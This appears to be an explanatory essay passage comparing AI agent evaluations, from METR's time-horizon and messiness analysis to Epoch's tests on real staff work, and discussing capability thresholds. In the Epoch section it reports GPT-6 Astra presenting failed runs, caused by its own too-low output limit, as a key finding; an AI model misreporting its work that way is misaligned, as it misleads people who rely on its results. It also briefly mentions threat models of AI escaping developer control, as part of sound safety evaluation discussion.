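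The agents couldn't run Python, so they couldn't catch such mistakes by testing their work. Agents normally can run code, so these scores probably understate what the same models could do with the hints. The agents also failed more often on tasks where an expert had to change more lines, but the number of files in the codebase didn't predict failure. This suggests that the size of the job mattered more than the size of the project, though 12 tasks provide only weak evidence.

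Khatri likewise concludes that agents fail for lack of skill, after examining changes that failed only a few tests. On one task, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail, then retried. Khatri attributes this failure to choosing the wrong design. The failure could also come from missing project context, because both designs are reasonable and one sentence from a maintainer would have settled which to use. The repository's context file didn't contain that sentence, so adding the file to the prompt couldn't help the agent choose.

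Newer models may make better use of such help. Hints on where to look added 20 percentage points for Opus 4.5 but only 10 for Claude Sonnet 4, and notes from practice added nearly 27 points for GPT-5.5. The pattern isn't consistent, since Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two points from its notes. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Even with the hints that helped it most, Opus 4.5 failed 38% of its runs.

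## What knowledge tests can and cannot say about autonomous work

If an agent fails a task when its prompt contains all the information it needs, missing project context isn't the cause, and missing technical knowledge may not be either. Questions about tools and techniques are the quickest way to compare models, but a high score doesn't show that a model can do a programmer's job. The main study by Kwa and colleagues included both quick questions and long jobs, and many models did well on the questions long before they could do the jobs.

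### The same models on short and long tasks

The shortest tasks in the study take a person between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of them to represent single steps in a programmer's work. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and `credentials.txt` is among the choices. In others, it must decide which team should investigate an alert or fill in a missing word of code. The researchers say that tasks under a minute measure knowledge relevant to professional software engineering. They deliberately designed these tasks so that none requires getting to know a project.

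The study also used 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes people about an hour, the agent has to infer from example files how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it.

| Model | Tasks under a minute | HCAST tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% |
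| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 99% | 46% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

GPT-3.5 answered 95% of the quick questions correctly but could do almost none of the longer work. Success on HCAST more than doubled from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the score on the quick questions was already 100% and could not rise.

The difference in task length could explain much of the gap. A later 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97% on the quick questions and 30% on HCAST, and had a time horizon of 8.6 minutes. For that horizon, the simple time-horizon formula gives a 98% chance of success on a ten-second task and 13% on a 56-minute one, whatever knowledge the tasks require. This calculation is partly circular, because METR estimated the horizon from the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where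 the tasks change from giving a single answer to working step by step on a computer. A gradual effect of length wouldn't produce that jump.

HCAST may also require knowledge that the quick questions don't cover, since it includes specialised work in cybersecurity and machine learning. But when Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they mostly saw other problems. Of 31 failures by the later version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 for o1. All but one of each model's other failures came from poor plans, faulty reasoning or giving up early, although a lack of knowledge may have caused some of the poor plans.

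The comparison shows that a model can know the basics of the profession and still fail a nearly self-contained task. It doesn't show that agents lacked project context, because the HCAST tasks need little of it. In a real codebase, missing project context adds to the difficulty.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test that keeps the type of task the same but varies how much models know about it. Models play the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and which they know a lot about, and its 2026 sequel, which they know less about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games of the original and 35% of its games of the sequel, while top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the results don't mean that knowledge makes models play worse. But like Ryle's chess pupil with his maxims, the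 model knew a lot about the original and still played far worse than the best players.

### What knowledge tests are good for

Knowledge tests are cheap to run, and they can help rank models even when they poorly measure what any one model can do. One reason is that the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Kwa and colleagues compared each pair of models' success rates task by task and found an average correlation of about 0.73. Much of this comes from length, since long tasks are hard for every model. When they looked only at how far each model did better or worse than a task's length predicted, the correlation fell to 0.38, so the models evidently shared other difficulties too. If the same tasks are hard for most models, a test made of one type of task should rank them in roughly the same order as a test made of another.

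Twelve models attempted both the quick questions and HCAST. Their rankings on the two sets have a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the correlation drops to 0.49, because the other ten models all scored between 97% and 100% on the quick questions, a difference of about two answers out of 66.

A harder knowledge test would separate strong models better, but their ranking would still depend on the subject. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167), so someone choosing a model for programming by its overall score would have picked the weaker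 one.

### Messy tasks

Real work often lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of a test. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make a task messy and gave each of the longer tasks a messiness score equal to the number of properties it had. The properties include an unfamiliar situation, surroundings that change while the agent works, mistakes the agent can't undo, scoring rules that the instructions don't fully explain, and a need to find information the agent couldn't have known in advance.

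They then compared the models' actual success on each HCAST task with the success its length predicted:

excess success = actual success rate − success rate predicted from length

Each additional messy property lowered agents' success rate on tasks of a given length by about 8 percentage points. For example, an agent that would normally solve 60% of tasks of a certain length would solve about 44% of those with two more messy properties than average. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

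Success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. So a clean test can track the pace of improvement fairly well while overstating how much messy work a model can do at any given time.

That conclusion may not extend to the messiest work. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, a task scoring 9 would fall about 47 points below the average task, and one scoring 15 about 96 points below. The decline can't stay linear that far, because many success rates would fall below zero.

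Kwa and colleagues also chose the properties partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them. This may exaggerate the effect, and it makes the list less suitable for much newer models. More importantly for work in a codebase, none of the 16 properties covers whether a task requires insiders' knowledge. The closest is whether it requires seeking information, which doesn't distinguish a fact in a file from a decision that nobody recorded. An agent could improve on all 16 and still be unable to guess why scikit-learn's maintainers preferred to remove a setting.

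A messier task can take people longer but be easier for an agent. One HCAST task asks for a fact from "the AR report", stored somewhere in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version in which folders had random numbers for names, files had names such as `final`, and the question no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

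In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file called it the "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. If o1 made about 50 attempts at each version, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the example shows that the time people need for a task can be a poor guide to how hard agents find it, as it was with the comments in METR's issue 11.

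### Whose work a time horizon describes

METR bases its time horizons mainly on how long contractors take to complete tasks, so it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

Critics reply that insiders do most software work, so a horizon based on outsiders' times can mislead employers about how much work an agent could take over. METR partly agrees, saying that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a codebase. Some jobs in METR's repository take a maintainer five minutes but contractors more than an hour. An agent that does one of these jobs passes a test rated at more than an hour, but saves the maintainer at most five minutes. Naam's calculation that horizons are dozens of times shorter on companies' internal work supports the criticism.

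Kwa and colleagues believe that METR's contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. The contractors' lack of context lengthens them, though METR designed most of its tasks to limit this effect. The two effects may not cancel out, because skill probably matters more in a self-contained task and knowledge of the project in an old repository.

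A horizon also depends on the field. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so even a perfect measurement on self-contained software tasks wouldn't apply to work in general.

Kwa and colleagues also argue that the distinction between insiders and outsiders could matter less once horizons are long enough. They chose a horizon of one month, or about 167 hours of full-time work, partly because new employees begin to finish their onboarding and produce value around then, although full onboarding can take more than a year. An AI that can do month-long tasks, they write, "could be capable of acquiring context like a human employee". It could then do both insiders' and outsiders' jobs.

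The argument is somewhat persuasive because long tasks create their own context. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent can't succeed at a month of such work without learning how the system works and using that knowledge. Goedecke describes the same process on a smaller scale, with agents forming and testing theories about a codebase.

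But an agent could learn all this from its own work, while a new employee also learns from colleagues. None of the tasks in the study requires cooperation with people or other agents, so success on longer versions wouldn't show that an agent can find out what a team has never written down. Without reliable notes or other lasting memory, the agent might also have to repeat the equivalent of a month's onboarding for every job.

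The argument may soon be testable. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was that models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, or earlier if the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 continued. Models that can do a week's work are now about two doublings short of that horizon. Two doublings would take about 14 months at the long-term rate of one every 207 days, or about nine months at the 143-day rate they found for 2024 models. A good test would put an agent with a one-month horizon on a private project for a month, then give it jobs that insiders find easy and compare it with a person hired the day it started.

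### Where things stand in late 2026

The best models now perform at the level of leading experts on problems that come with everything needed to solve them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. The model solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Graders first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

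This test requires much more than recall, since the problems were unpublished and each involved a long chain of reasoning. But it doesn't require a model to find out what a particular group of people wants. A physicist could solve a problem from the question and a knowledge of physics, without ever having met the people who wrote it.

Freelance work is closer to ordinary employment. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, all of which clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds on a project if people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

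A freelancer usually gets a brief and some files, and has no history with the client. The index therefore tests agents on work done by roughly the type of worker METR describes when explaining time horizons. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year shows how quickly agents have improved at work that outsiders can do. The best agent still falls short on most projects, but missing insider knowledge can't be the main reason, because an outsider completed each one successfully.

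Epoch AI's test of agents on its own work requires more of them. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

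Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch could safely hand a task over only at a score of 100%, because at any lower score someone has to find and correct the faults. A model that scores 65% therefore hasn't necessarily done 65% of the work, as it may have met the easier criteria.

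In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone trained in running experiments could have caught this mistake without knowing anything about Epoch.

In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's house style. It didn't apply the style well and put too much information in its chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. The model may be weak at design in general, or it may have failed to learn a standard that is easier to show than to describe. The designer also had practice in the style and perhaps corrections from colleagues, which a set of examples can't fully replace.

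Epoch had to remove one basic charting task because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. More generally, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to use judgement or pick up patterns from examples.

In the November round, Hong found that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent that can't tell when its own work is worse is unlikely to improve it by checking it again, or to notice that it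 needs to ask for help.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Yet the two models were 17 points apart on real work, which shows that benchmarks can fail to show differences between models as well as give a wrong measure of how much they can do.

These tests differ both in how much project context they need and in how open-ended the work is. Another test, InnovationEval, helps to separate the two. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement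 that the human researchers had found.

| Test | Project context needed | How open-ended | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | None | Low: one correct answer | 49 of 50 solved |
| Remote Labor Index | Little beyond the client's brief and files | Varies by project | 41.3% of projects at a professional standard |
| InnovationEval | Little | High: any new technique | 15% of the human improvement |
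| Epoch's own work | A new employee's | High on many tasks | No task at the employee standard |

The 41.3% and 15% results are on different scales, so they aren't comparable. But the models did poorly on InnovationEval even though it depends on public knowledge and experiments they could run themselves, which suggests that they lack more than project context. The failures that Hong and colleagues describe also look more like poor judgement than missing facts. Epoch's results therefore don't show that missing project context is the main obstacle to automating its work. To test this, Epoch could give the same models a colleague's answers to their questions, or have a new hire do the tasks under the same conditions.

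### How thresholds can overstate autonomy

These distinctions matter for safety because developers use tests to decide which precautions a model requires. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to doing so. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on release. Their concerns include AI systems that help develop weapons and systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control.

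Suppose a developer had set a threshold for autonomous work at 90% on METR's quick questions. GPT-3.5 would have crossed it while completing 1% of the HCAST tasks. The developer might have spent money on safeguards against something the model couldn't do, and people might have taken later warnings less seriously. Once models scored 100%, the test could not have detected the large improvement that followed.

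Knowledge tests are suited to measuring some dangers, such as the risk that a model could tell a malicious person how to do something harmful. The model doesn't have to work independently in that case, because the person can do the work. Developers therefore need a separate threshold for each type of danger, and they shouldn't treat a high score in biology or programming as evidence of autonomy.

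Replacing knowledge questions with long software tasks solves only part of the problem. An agent's change may pass the automated tests even though a maintainer would reject it, and self-contained tasks don't test whether the agent can find out what a project needs. An AI developer that wants to know whether AI could take over its researchers' work would learn more from tasks like Epoch's, judged by experienced employees. Such tests are slow and expensive, and Epoch's covers only a handful of tasks at one small organisation.

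### How thresholds can understate what agents do

Testing an agent as an outsider can underestimate it, because a company that uses agents seriously will give them context files, notes, access to past discussions and colleagues who correct them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 would have missed a 50% threshold without Edwards and colleagues' hints on where to look, but met it with them.

Whether the evaluator should supply project context depends on the danger being tested for. An AI system trying to survive outside its developer's control would often face unfamiliar computers with nobody to explain them, so a test without context might be realistic. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, the relevant setting is the developer's own company, where agents work on code that their colleagues know thoroughly and the company has every reason to give them whatever information they need.

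METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of this increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

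Owen and Bye published their results in the same month. In InnovationEval, agents working independently got only 15% of the way to a human discovery. But a research group can become much faster even if its agents can't make discoveries alone, because its researchers can choose the idea, explain the background and reject bad results while the agents write the code and run the experiments. The InnovationEval result on its own therefore doesn't show that AI was still contributing little to AI research.

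Another estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than double individual researchers' productivity. The estimate depends on those assumptions, and counts of merged code have all the problems of earlier studies of output. It also concerns people working with agents rather than agents working autonomously.

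None of this evidence measures how much project context contributed. Anthropic's researchers also have strong models, plenty of computing power and long practice in using agents, which may also have contributed. A direct test would give the company's agents the same internal tasks with and without its documents and advice from its staff. METR's assessment shows that AI can have a large effect inside an organisation even when agents perform poorly alone, so a low score on a test of agents working alone isn't enough to rule out that danger.

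One way to deal with this is to base a threshold on the rate of progress itself, as Anthropic's safety policy does. Its threshold applies if the company either observes AI speeding up progress or expects it to. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This kind of threshold counts the combined effect of agents, context and people, so it doesn't depend on how well an agent works alone. But most of the evidence is inside the company. The published assessment leaves out most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.
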